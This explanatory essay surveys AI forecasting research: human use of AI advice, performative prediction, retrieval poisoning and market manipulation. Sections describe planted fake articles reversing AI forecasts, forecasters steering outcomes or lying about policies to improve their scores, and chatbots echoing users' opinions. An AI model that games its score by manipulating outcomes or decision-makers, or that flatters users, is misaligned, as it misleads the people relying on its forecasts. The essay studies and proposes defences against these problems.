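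In the closest thing to a test of advice, four models reviewed a weaker model's plans for a game in 36 worlds. The researchers then ran each plan forward four times for 20 turns. Compared with plans the weaker model revised alone, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the game score by 1.40 points on average, and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting. Four advisers are too few to establish which skills make advice useful.

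In one game, the player mistook a conditional chance of losing a city for a certainty. Claude corrected this and spent the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered. Replaying the game shows how much research the precaution held back, but a real government that arms against an attack that never comes can't tell whether it wasted the money or deterred the enemy.

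## Do people decide better with AI forecasts and advice?

Suppose a health ministry can buy vaccine doses for $20 million, and the doses will save $100 million if an outbreak comes. Buying makes sense if the chance of an outbreak is above 20%. The minister believes it is 10%. An AI system correctly estimates 30%. If the minister raises their own estimate only to 15%, the ministry still doesn't buy, and it gives up an expected gain of $10 million (0.3 × 100 − 20).

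An AI forecast improves a decision only if it is more accurate than what the person already believed, the person shifts their belief far enough towards it, and the new belief favours a different choice. Forecasting tournaments test only accuracy. Some experiments also test whether people revise their beliefs sensibly, but very few measure the effect on decisions.

### People with a chatbot to consult

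In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people from an online panel to forecast six figures for the end of that year, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of commercial flights in operation (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone had an AI assistant. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, much weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

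People with the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and people with the deliberately poor one had an error 28% lower. Chance could explain the difference between the two. Yet the poor assistant's own forecasts were much worse. It overestimated the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, accounts for much of this puzzle. Many people gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The poor assistant steered its users towards much higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the data, so the result needs repeating.

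Even then, the poor assistant helped, perhaps by giving people a sense of scale for unfamiliar quantities or by making them think for longer. But no group worked without AI, so the control group's weak model, which wouldn't forecast, might instead have made that group worse than unaided people. The researchers think this is unlikely, but they can't rule it out with their data.

The poor assistant's effect on the group was worse than its effect on individuals. When the Bitcoin question is excluded, its users were individually more accurate than the control group, but their median forecast had almost twice the error of the control group's (0.28 against 0.15 on the study's scale). When people pick up the same mistake from an assistant, their errors don't cancel out.

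The experiment tested whether people update on AI advice, but participants didn't have to make any decisions. It is also dated, because the assistant couldn't search the web and models of that period forecast worse than human crowds. The researchers warned that the value of having a person involved might be temporary, as it was in chess. By their account, people could improve chess programs' play from about 1994 to 2004, after which the programs were far stronger.

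### A pilot with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on that scale with models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is a pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), which put 78 students and other adults into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each used one of four models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten Polymarket questions, and its members then forecast individually. Ming afterwards grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

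| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The models alone (average) | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 AI users had an average score of about 0.136, barely better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. People who used the model to confirm a guess would have done better by always answering 50%. Those who reasoned with it beat every model but did slightly worse than the market.

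The labels may be unreliable. People who adopted a model's answer should have scored about the same as the model, but their error was almost twice as large. A group of nine could also be as few as three teams, and each team got its own ten random questions, so a group might have scored well because a few questions were easy. The successful users also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, and the pilot can't show whether their way of working caused their accuracy.

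*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. People follow incorrect AI advice and ignore correct advice.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a preprint from the University of Michigan and two other business schools, reports that human judgment made a model's forecasts worse. The study compared predictions of which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. Language models compared every pair of projects, 346 managers each judged a share of the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

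The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Merging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, lower than Gemini's score alone.

Neither the investor nor Gemini had access to the other's analysis. The researchers combined the finished rankings by simple averaging and voting. As they note, the study therefore tests whether adding a human opinion to a model's improves accuracy, not whether an investor who worked with Gemini would have done better.

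Equal weighting looks like the obvious culprit, but the published figures suggest that the two rankings simply overlapped too much. If two rankings have accuracies *a* and *b* and a correlation of *c* with each other, an equal mix has an accuracy of roughly

(*a* + *b*) ÷ √(2 + 2*c*).

A result of 0.67 implies that *c*, the correlation between the investor's ranking and Gemini's, was about 0.58. With a correlation that high, even the best possible weights would have scored 0.74, the same as Gemini alone, and the investor's ranking would have received almost no weight. If *c* had been only 0.2, the equal mix would have scored about 0.77.

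The comparison also favours the single model because the researchers identified Gemini as the best only after seeing the results. A firm would have to choose a model in advance and might choose badly, since the models' ranking in a second set of 26 projects had a correlation of only 0.54 with their ranking in the first. The identical summaries also left out anything an investor might learn by phoning the founder.

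One of the study's measures shows that the more accurate forecaster can be the worse guide to a particular choice, in this case which five projects to back. The managers' five top-ranked projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's raised only 50% as much, even though the investor's overall ranking was much better. The managers mostly misjudged mediocre projects, whereas the investor missed some of the most successful ones. This measure depends heavily on one or two picks, because the largest project alone raised about 41% of the top five's total.

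Csaszar and his co-authors cite two other 2026 experiments in which people did interact with models. Kanis and colleagues found that using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time. Camuffo and colleagues found that the tool's design affected whether users questioned its advice or passively accepted it.

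### When does a weaker adviser help?

Someone who is usually less accurate than an AI can still improve its forecasts. Suppose the AI is typically 10 percentage points away from the true probability and an expert is typically 20 points away, and neither tends to be too high or too low overall. If the expert's forecast gets a weight of *w* and the AI's gets the rest, the average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² × 0.01 + *w*² × 0.04 + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × 0.02,

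where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

| Weight on the expert | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0080 | 0.0112 |
| 40% | 0.0100 | 0.0148 |
| 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0175 |

If the AI's and the expert's errors are independent, giving the expert 20% of the weight reduces the squared error by 20% compared with using the AI alone. At 40% there is no benefit, and at 50% the squared error is 25% higher than with the AI alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, giving the expert any weight increases the squared error.

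Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, found a real example in which the AI was the weaker adviser. They used 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical method. The best of four language models, working without search, had a Brier score 25% worse than those forecasts. Yet the existing forecasts improved by 3.35% when the models' answers were mixed in using weights learned from earlier questions, a small gain of about 0.0025 on the Brier scale. The models had more influence on the mixture where few people had traded or forecast.

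When the models were shown the existing forecast before giving their own, the potential gain from combining the two fell by about half. People may anchor on a number in the same way, so the minister has good reason to write down her own estimate before looking at the AI's.

The right weight to give an AI's forecast is hard to know in advance, especially when the model is new or the question is unusual. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what someone can safely do without knowing how accurate the AI is. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, giving it a small weight is sure to help on average. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a small weight helps only if the AI is accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to make up for the overlap in their errors.

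Byun and Wilder found that GPT-5's errors tended to run in the same direction as people's, both on ForecastBench and in predictions of social science experiments. Asking the model to take a contrarian view reduced the correlation, but it turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. Some correlation is automatic, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

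Asking another chatbot is different from asking another person because chatbots tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions. But his figures imply that averaging the three forecasts would have improved the Brier score to about 0.150, from 0.161 for the best single model, so he goes too far in calling the models in effect a single oracle.

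For yes-or-no decisions, Berger and colleagues propose a rule that requires no weights. A person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer is used, and if they disagree, a second person chooses. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%, and the second person gets 70% of those disagreements right. The rule is then right about 83% of the time, better than the AI alone. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only about 87% of the time, worse than the AI alone.

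In six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people, and it needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. It works best when people and machines are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. The best bots and Metaculus's Pros are now about equally accurate, but their forecasts seem too similar for averaging to help much. Good Judgment, which has a business interest in keeping its own forecasters involved, argues that the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI".

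### Use by governments and companies

Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News, which does not mention any decision that changed as a result. Governments often keep such advice confidential, so this omission is only weak evidence that none did. The clearest claim of an effect comes from co-founder Toby Shevlane, who told the newspaper that customers already use Mantic's forecasts when making trading decisions. But he is selling the forecasts, and we don't know from his account what the customers would have done without them.

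Bright Line Watch has published AI forecasts about American democracy with each system's written reasons. Readers can search the reasons and see which questions have since resolved, and the group leaves resolved and cancelled questions on the page to keep the record complete. The forecasts date from different weeks, with Mantic's made on 16 June and the experts' survey closing on 27 July, so some disagreements may only reflect later news. The project informs public debate, but no particular decision depends on it.

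Forecasts inform choices more directly in operational planning. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes research on refitting ships. Planners there have to schedule tasks of uncertain length, so they know exactly which numbers they need, as foreign ministers rarely do. Combining experts' knowledge with machine predictions gave better estimates of how long each task would take, and schedules built on those estimates were more robust.

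*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews foreign policy tests in which models predict events, such as votes in the UN Security Council. A model could do well on these tests and still give poor advice about how to win a vote. The Freeciv experiment measured the results of advice, but the player receiving it was another AI.

None of these accounts includes a government decision that an AI forecast changed. An agency could test for this effect by giving AI forecasts to a random half of its teams before they make similar decisions, such as which grants to renew, and then comparing the two groups' choices and results.

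### Between the forecast and the decision

A forecast of an outbreak leaves out whether the doses will arrive in time and people will take them. The minister would also learn more from a forecast broken into parts. If the AI's 30% combines a 60% chance that the virus reaches the country with a 50% chance that it then spreads, she can check each part against what she knows. Unpublished data on immunity might persuade her that the chance of spread is only 25%. The overall chance is then 15%, and she would be right not to buy. If she had instead averaged her original 10% with the AI's 30%, the result would have included any errors in her estimate along with her knowledge about immunity.

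But breaking a forecast into parts also makes it easier to argue away. If the minister doesn't want to spend the money, she can lower each part by a fifth, which looks modest, and the overall forecast falls from 30% to 19%, just below the point at which she should buy.

Csaszar and colleagues argue that written reasoning makes an AI's forecast easier to challenge than an executive's gut feeling. This is true if the reasoning produced the forecast, but a fluent explanation written afterward to justify the forecast may persuade people without showing them what would change it.

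Flattery is harder to detect. Astral Codex Ten complains that a chatbot may infer the user's opinion from earlier conversations and repeat it. Tournaments don't test for this, since a bot on Metaculus has no user to please. A system with an excellent record could still shift its forecast towards the minister's 10% once she has revealed it. She could have an aide ask the question in neutral words from a new account.

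People can also defer too much to AI, but discouraging deference has drawbacks. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that responded with questions instead of answers. Those who would otherwise have copied its answers did no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience at 1 or 2 out of 10. When a model is more accurate than its user, copying its answers is often best. Deference is most dangerous on questions unlike those in the model's track record, where users can't tell from a confident number whether it is reliable.

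Finally, some people don't want to hear the forecast. When Scott Alexander rejected the low AI forecasts for a US-China treaty, his movement had just put its money and energy into achieving one. He admits this looks bad in an essay about other people's stubbornness. A campaign can be worthwhile even if it only slightly raises a small chance of success, and he may be right that AI systems aren't good at this kind of question. But a leader could say the same about any unwelcome forecast on a large, unusual question, and those are the questions leaders most need help with.

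### Will leaders listen?

Alexander is pessimistic about politics. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and he doubts that another expert opinion will stop them just because it comes from an AI. People also don't consult the capable AI they already have. He sees technically minded people post claims they could have disproved by briefly asking a chatbot, sometimes one they are building or have invested in.

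Telling the Future is more hopeful, because AI makes it much easier to analyse every alternative. A system can do a week of the newsletter author's research in half an hour, and it can answer follow-up questions. The minister could ask about a smaller order, a later order or a different vaccine before her meeting ends. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch, which sells such forecasts, expects today's decision-making to seem like "complete Stone Age thinking" by 2030.

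Alexander hopes for a slower process, in which AI systems earn public trust through some very good calls over many years. He thinks experts lost that trust through a few very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s. People who find an 11% chance suspiciously precise from a person may accept it from a computer, and everyone can use the same well-known AI product, whereas a famous forecaster has limited time. But people who trust a forecast because it comes from a computer could just as easily trust a bad forecaster. Public records of past forecasts, including the failures, would give them a better reason to trust new ones.

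## What changes once people act on AI forecasts?

A trusted forecast can change the event it is about. If a well-known AI system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the system forecasts an epidemic, a government may prevent the epidemic. People who would profit from a particular forecast also gain a reason to tamper with the system.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast can make it wrong, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for its own effect and still come true. In 2020 Perdomo and his co-authors introduced *performative prediction*, the modern framework for studying models whose predictions change the data that developers later use to test and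 retrain them.

The property website Zillow's price estimates, for example, directly affect what homes sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022). AI forecasts of public events probably have much less influence so far, so most of the research on them is mathematical.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of a run on a bank makes the run happen with probability

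*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* changes the chance of the event to 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 20% is then wrong once people read it, because the chance becomes 32%. If the forecaster corrects the figure to 32%, the chance rises to 39%, and further corrections approach 50% in ever smaller steps. Only a forecast of 50% is still accurate after publication, because it solves *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and mathematicians call this solution a *fixed point*.

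Depositors may respond more sharply than this. Few people move their savings over a small risk, but above some level everyone fears being last in the queue. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with an S-shaped response:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Now 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, but 60% is unstable. A forecaster who starts at 55% and keeps correcting the figure will end up at 10%, while one who starts at 65% will end up at 90%. Both final forecasts are honest and accurate, but the bank will probably survive after a forecast of 10% and collapse after one of 90%, so the forecaster's choice between them largely decides what happens.

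### Why accuracy stops rewarding honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. If a forecaster gives probability *p* to an event whose true probability is *q*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. Normally the forecaster can't change the second term. But when *q* depends on *p*, they can reduce that term by choosing a forecast that moves *q* closer to 0 or 1, which makes the event more predictable.

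In the first bank example, the expected score is 0.20 + 0.20*p*(1 − *p*). The honest forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the worst possible result. Announcing 0% or 100% scores 0.20, although each is wrong by 20 percentage points. The log score doesn't solve the problem either, because its best-scoring forecasts are about 17% and 83%, when the true chances are about 30% and 70%.

With the S-shaped response, the forecaster gets the best Brier score by announcing that a run is certain.

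| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases to give the honest forecast the best score. They also prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. The error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth of a point, the forecast with the best Brier score is at most 5 points from the true chance.

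A model trained on past events can't directly learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because its answers can't change what has already happened. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, suggests other ways this behaviour could arise. A very capable system might search for whichever forecast would score best once published. Commercial competition could also favour forecasters who make self-fulfilling predictions, even if nobody intends it.

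For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. But such a rule must penalize the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes it impractical for paying people or training models. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

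*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring only the gap between the forecast *p* and the true probability *q*, which is (*p* − *q*)² for the Brier score. Nobody observes *q*, but the gap can be estimated from repeated cases. If the same forecast applies to two independent cases with outcomes *o*₁ and *o*₂, the product (*p* − *o*₁)(*p* − *o*₂) equals (*p* − *q*)² on average. This could work for medical predictions about many similar patients, but a run on a particular bank provides only one outcome.

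Another approach is to train the forecaster as if it had no influence, by repeatedly fitting it to the outcomes that follow its latest forecasts. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, as the corrections did in the bank example. The forecaster then has no incentive to cause or prevent a run. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches.

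### Warnings that people heed

Boeken and colleagues use Covid-19 to illustrate the opposite problem, a forecast that makes itself false. Suppose a ministry restricts gatherings whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 20%, and the true chance is 70% without restrictions and 10% with them. No forecast can then be correct, because any forecast of 20% or less is too low and any forecast above 20% is too high.

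If a forecaster warns of a 70% chance of an event, and the ministry responds with restrictions that cut the chance to 10%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.45 (lower is better). A rival who said 10%, and whom the ministry ignored, has an expected score of 0.09. Judged by these scores, the forecaster looks alarmist and less wise than the rival, even though the warning led to the restrictions that reduced the risk.

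Training on this record would teach a model that such situations rarely lead to outbreaks. If the ministry then relied on the model's low forecasts, it would stop imposing restrictions and outbreaks would return, until further training raised the forecasts again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the general cycle in which predictions change the data used for retraining. Developers could leave every question where somebody acted on the forecast out of the training data, but they would lose the warnings that mattered most.

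Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast here. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can always be approximately calibrated, however people respond. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could randomly say 20% one time in six and 21% the rest of the time. Outbreaks would follow 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 20% overall. The record would look good to anyone who grouped the two together, but the ministry would in effect be deciding on restrictions at random.

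A better solution is to publish two conditional forecasts, 70% without restrictions and 10% with them. Both remain correct whatever the ministry does, as long as the restrictions are the only way the forecast affects the outbreak. If people read the forecast and stay home voluntarily, 70% is too high. Some epidemiologists avoid this problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

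Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation because the forecaster can influence which option the ministry chooses. In an example Hudson repeats from earlier work on decision-making, one policy has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the ministry chooses the first, and the expected log score (multiplied by 100) is −69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first policy a 20% chance, the ministry chooses the second, and the expected score improves to −56 because the second policy's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because the ministry never tries the first policy.

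Hudson proposes to fix this by using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the others, the same formula as Metaculus's peer score. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the ministry towards a predictable policy, because such a policy makes the question easier for its rivals too. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but real forecasters don't. In small experiments, training models this way also removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned, and did so faster than only removing the incentive for it.

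Boeken and colleagues show that the forecaster's reward can instead depend partly on how well the decision turns out. That gives the forecaster and the ministry the same goal, but the ministry must first put a value on every outcome.

### Planted news and thin markets

Someone who wants a certain forecast can also try to change what the system reads. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added invented news articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones, then had small open models forecast 500 resolved ForecastBench questions. A single article arguing against the original forecast moved it to the other side of 50% in 56% of cases. Five such articles per question worsened the best system's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. Whether the articles named a major news agency or an obscure website as their source made no difference.

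These systems were weak forecasters. Even without false articles, the ones that read news did worse than they would have by giving every question a 15% chance, the share of questions that resolved "yes". Their forecasts also shifted easily. Adding five balanced articles moved between 17% and 32% of forecasts across the 50% line.

But stronger models are vulnerable too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five models from leading developers. Adding an invented article to the news a model read reversed 82% of opposing forecasts about share prices and 74% of those on questions from prediction markets and ForecastBench. A real article in the same position had a much smaller effect.

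They also rebuilt Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster and xAI's ForecastBench system from published descriptions. Both systems are accurate because they search widely, but this also led them to the planted article in about nine in ten runs. On political questions, the article reversed 63% of opposing forecasts in the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and 74% in the rebuilt xAI system. The rebuilt systems searched archives of only a few thousand passages, so a planted article might be harder to find on the open web. Still, Lu and Zhang's systems retrieved most of the planted articles from a far larger collection.

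The models could not reliably check the news. When Zhang and Stadie asked them whether individual passages were fabricated, they flagged 98% of the false passages but also 46% of the real ones. In the AIA system, the supervisor noted thin sourcing in 29% of the affected runs, but its confidence was seldom high enough for it to replace the forecast.

A system could keep a good public track record while someone manipulates its forecasts in this way. Average accuracy barely changed in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, because the invented stories sometimes pointed towards what happened. In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, false articles arguing for "no" even improved the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22, because most questions resolved "no".

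Defences against false articles have worked only partly in tests. Zhang and Stadie combined a filter for suspicious passages with separate runs on different parts of the archive. This stopped small attacks but not larger ones. It also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack and discarded 39% of the genuine news. The separate runs require control over the search index, which systems that search the open web don't have. Accepting only well-known publishers worked in Lu and Zhang's tests until the false articles used those publishers' names, so a developer would need a way to verify where an article came from. Neither study reports a real attack on an AI forecaster, though fake press releases have moved share prices.

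People can also influence AI forecasts by trading in prediction markets, because many forecasting systems use market prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. Bridgewater's best combined forecast for heavily traded markets gives the price about two thirds of the weight, so pushing the price up by 15 percentage points would raise the forecast by about 10.

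Trading volume isn't a reliable sign that a price is safe to use. TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* (2026) cites a Columbia University study that attributed about 25% of Polymarket's past volume to likely *wash trading*, in which traders in effect trade with themselves. Companies that run prediction markets can also spread false news. Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you* reports that in August 2026, Polymarket's main X account falsely claimed that New York's mayor would require ID at city-owned grocery stores, and used the attention to promote a market about the stores.

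The simplest way to manipulate people with forecasts is to publish only the accurate ones that favour one side. Suppose a programme has five targets, each with an independent 70% chance of success. The chance of meeting all five is 17%, and the chance of meeting at least one is over 99%. An opponent could publish the first forecast and a supporter the second. Agreeing on the question before anyone sees a forecast makes this kind of selection harder.

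### When many people ask similar models

People who consult different AI models may still make the same mistakes. The errors of Spiro's three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, and he puts the usual figure for people in a crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging a very large number of forecasts would remove only 23% of the variance of a single forecaster's error at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 80% at 0.2.

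Newer models also give similar answers. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models on 104 football matches and found an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities. Some of that agreement is expected, because good forecasters should all favour a strong team over a weak one, so the models' errors may be less correlated than their probabilities. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found highly correlated predictions among many leading models on Metaculus questions, though Grok 4 differed more from the rest.

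*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. Its evidence comes partly from multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may be weaker in forecasting. If it holds, people who each switch to the most accurate model could improve their own forecasts while making society's mistakes more alike.

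Markets and AI models still seem to make somewhat different errors. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of models' errors and the size of the market's. That difference could shrink as more traders use AI. If many funds rely on similar models, and those models forecast a run on a bank, the funds may all sell its shares at once. The fall in price could then frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, causing the run.

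Evidence that AI errors have already spread to human forecasters is weak. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards what AI models later predicted, but he found no significant AI influence after allowing for the crowd's movement towards the actual outcomes. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot, because they are skilled forecasters.

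The main danger for institutions is losing the protection of a second opinion. Suppose a bank's regulator and its largest investor each miss one serious problem in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same problem only once in a hundred cases. If both rely on the same model, that could rise to one in ten. Using different models may not help against planted news, since all five models in Zhang and Stadie's study usually followed the false article. The regulator and the investor could use different companies' systems, get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

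## Who gains from good AI forecasts?

The same accurate forecast can benefit different people, depending on who uses it and how. Suppose an AI system correctly raises its estimate of the chance of an epidemic from 5% to 30%. A hedge fund could buy shares in a vaccine maker before their price rises, at the expense of whoever sells them. A government could order scarce doses ahead of its neighbours. A health agency could publish the estimate so that every hospital in the region can prepare.

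### Trading, rivalry and shared problems

In trading, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 50 cents. If the true chance is 60%, a buyer who knows this expects to make 10 cents, and the seller expects to lose 10 cents. The side that expects to lose may still have a good reason to trade. An airline, for example, may accept an expected loss on an oil contract because the contract protects it against a price rise.

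When two sides compete, foresight helps the side that has more of it. Suppose two parties contest ten seats, three of which are close, and each can campaign seriously in only three. If only one party can tell which seats are close, it wins all three of those. If both can tell, or neither can, each wins 1.5 of the close seats on average.

When people face a shared problem, one person can use a forecast without taking anything from the others. Suppose ten countries can each spend $2 million on testing travellers. Testing would save each country $20 million if an epidemic came. If the chance of an epidemic is 5%, the expected saving is $1 million, so no country would pay for testing. If the chance is 30%, the expected saving is $6 million, and each country gains $4 million on average from testing.

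| Use | Only one side has the forecast | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Buyer gains 10 cents, seller loses 10 cents | Price rises to 60 cents, no profit |
| Election | One party gains 1.5 seats, the other loses 1.5 | No change |
| Epidemic | One country gains $4 million | Ten countries gain $40 million |

Traders and rivals therefore have a reason to keep a good forecast secret, while a health agency has a reason to publish it. Real cases can mix these incentives. For example, two rival states may both gain from an accurate forecast that a war between them would ruin both.

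### What AI traders report earning

Hedge funds were the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, but Preseen hopes to earn more from governments, insurers and other businesses. In La Gazette France's *L'IA qui prédit l'avenir, de quoi attirer la finance, les entreprises*, co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says Preseen sells forecasts instead of running its own fund because these customers are a much larger market. That may be true, but a company with a large and lasting trading advantage would also have a strong reason to start a fund.

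Theo Summer, Preseen's other co-founder, is the developer who reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. At fair odds, no strategy has more than about a 1-in-55,000 chance of multiplying money that many times. If a million people tried, we could expect up to about 18 to succeed by luck. But few people keep reinvesting so aggressively, and AI systems can spread their bets over hundreds of markets a week, so skill probably explains much of the gain. Summer doesn't expect to repeat it. He told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and that people with similar systems were now competing with him.

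FutureSearch's reported gain of 6% on $100,000 is weaker evidence. If the company had made 100 independent bets of $1,000 at even odds, luck alone would typically have moved the total by about $10,000 either way, more than the $6,000 it gained. With 1,000 bets of $100, the typical swing would be about $3,200. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported the company's claim that it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. These figures may cover different periods or accounts, and a company that reports its own results can choose which periods and accounts to include.

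Results look worse in tests that report every participant. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading general models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. All six lost money, with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%. A version of Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead in early February but finished 20% down, so a report written in February would have described a success. On Polymarket, where the models could choose their own markets, they lost only 1.1% on average, although one never traded. In three days of simulated trading there, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%, so a 6% gain proves little by itself.

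These models had web search but no specialised forecasting scaffold, and doing more research didn't improve their results. They also faced trading costs, which forecasting tournaments don't have. For example, a model that buys at 50 cents and can resell at only 48 has lost 4%.

General-purpose agents haven't done much better in other markets. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) distinguishes the return from holding shares in a rising market (beta) from the return due to skill (alpha). Some of its six agents beat the American stock market, but a simple rule of following price trends made more than any of them. The agents earned as much without headlines as with them, because they acted on the news too late to profit. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) examined two large fleets of agents trading cryptocurrencies for users, one of which traded real money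 in 3,505 accounts. It found no skill at predicting the direction of prices in either fleet.

None of this rules out an advantage for specialised systems or private data. But nobody seems to have counted how many specialised systems tried to beat the markets and failed.

### Who pays for the profits?

The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that ordinary traders lost $583.5 million on the prediction market Kalshi between July 2021 and May 2026, $371.6 million of it on sport. The estimated loss is just under 2% of the $32 billion traded. The institute, an American think tank that wants tighter regulation, couldn't identify individual users, so it counted everyone who accepted a posted offer as an ordinary trader, though some were surely professionals.

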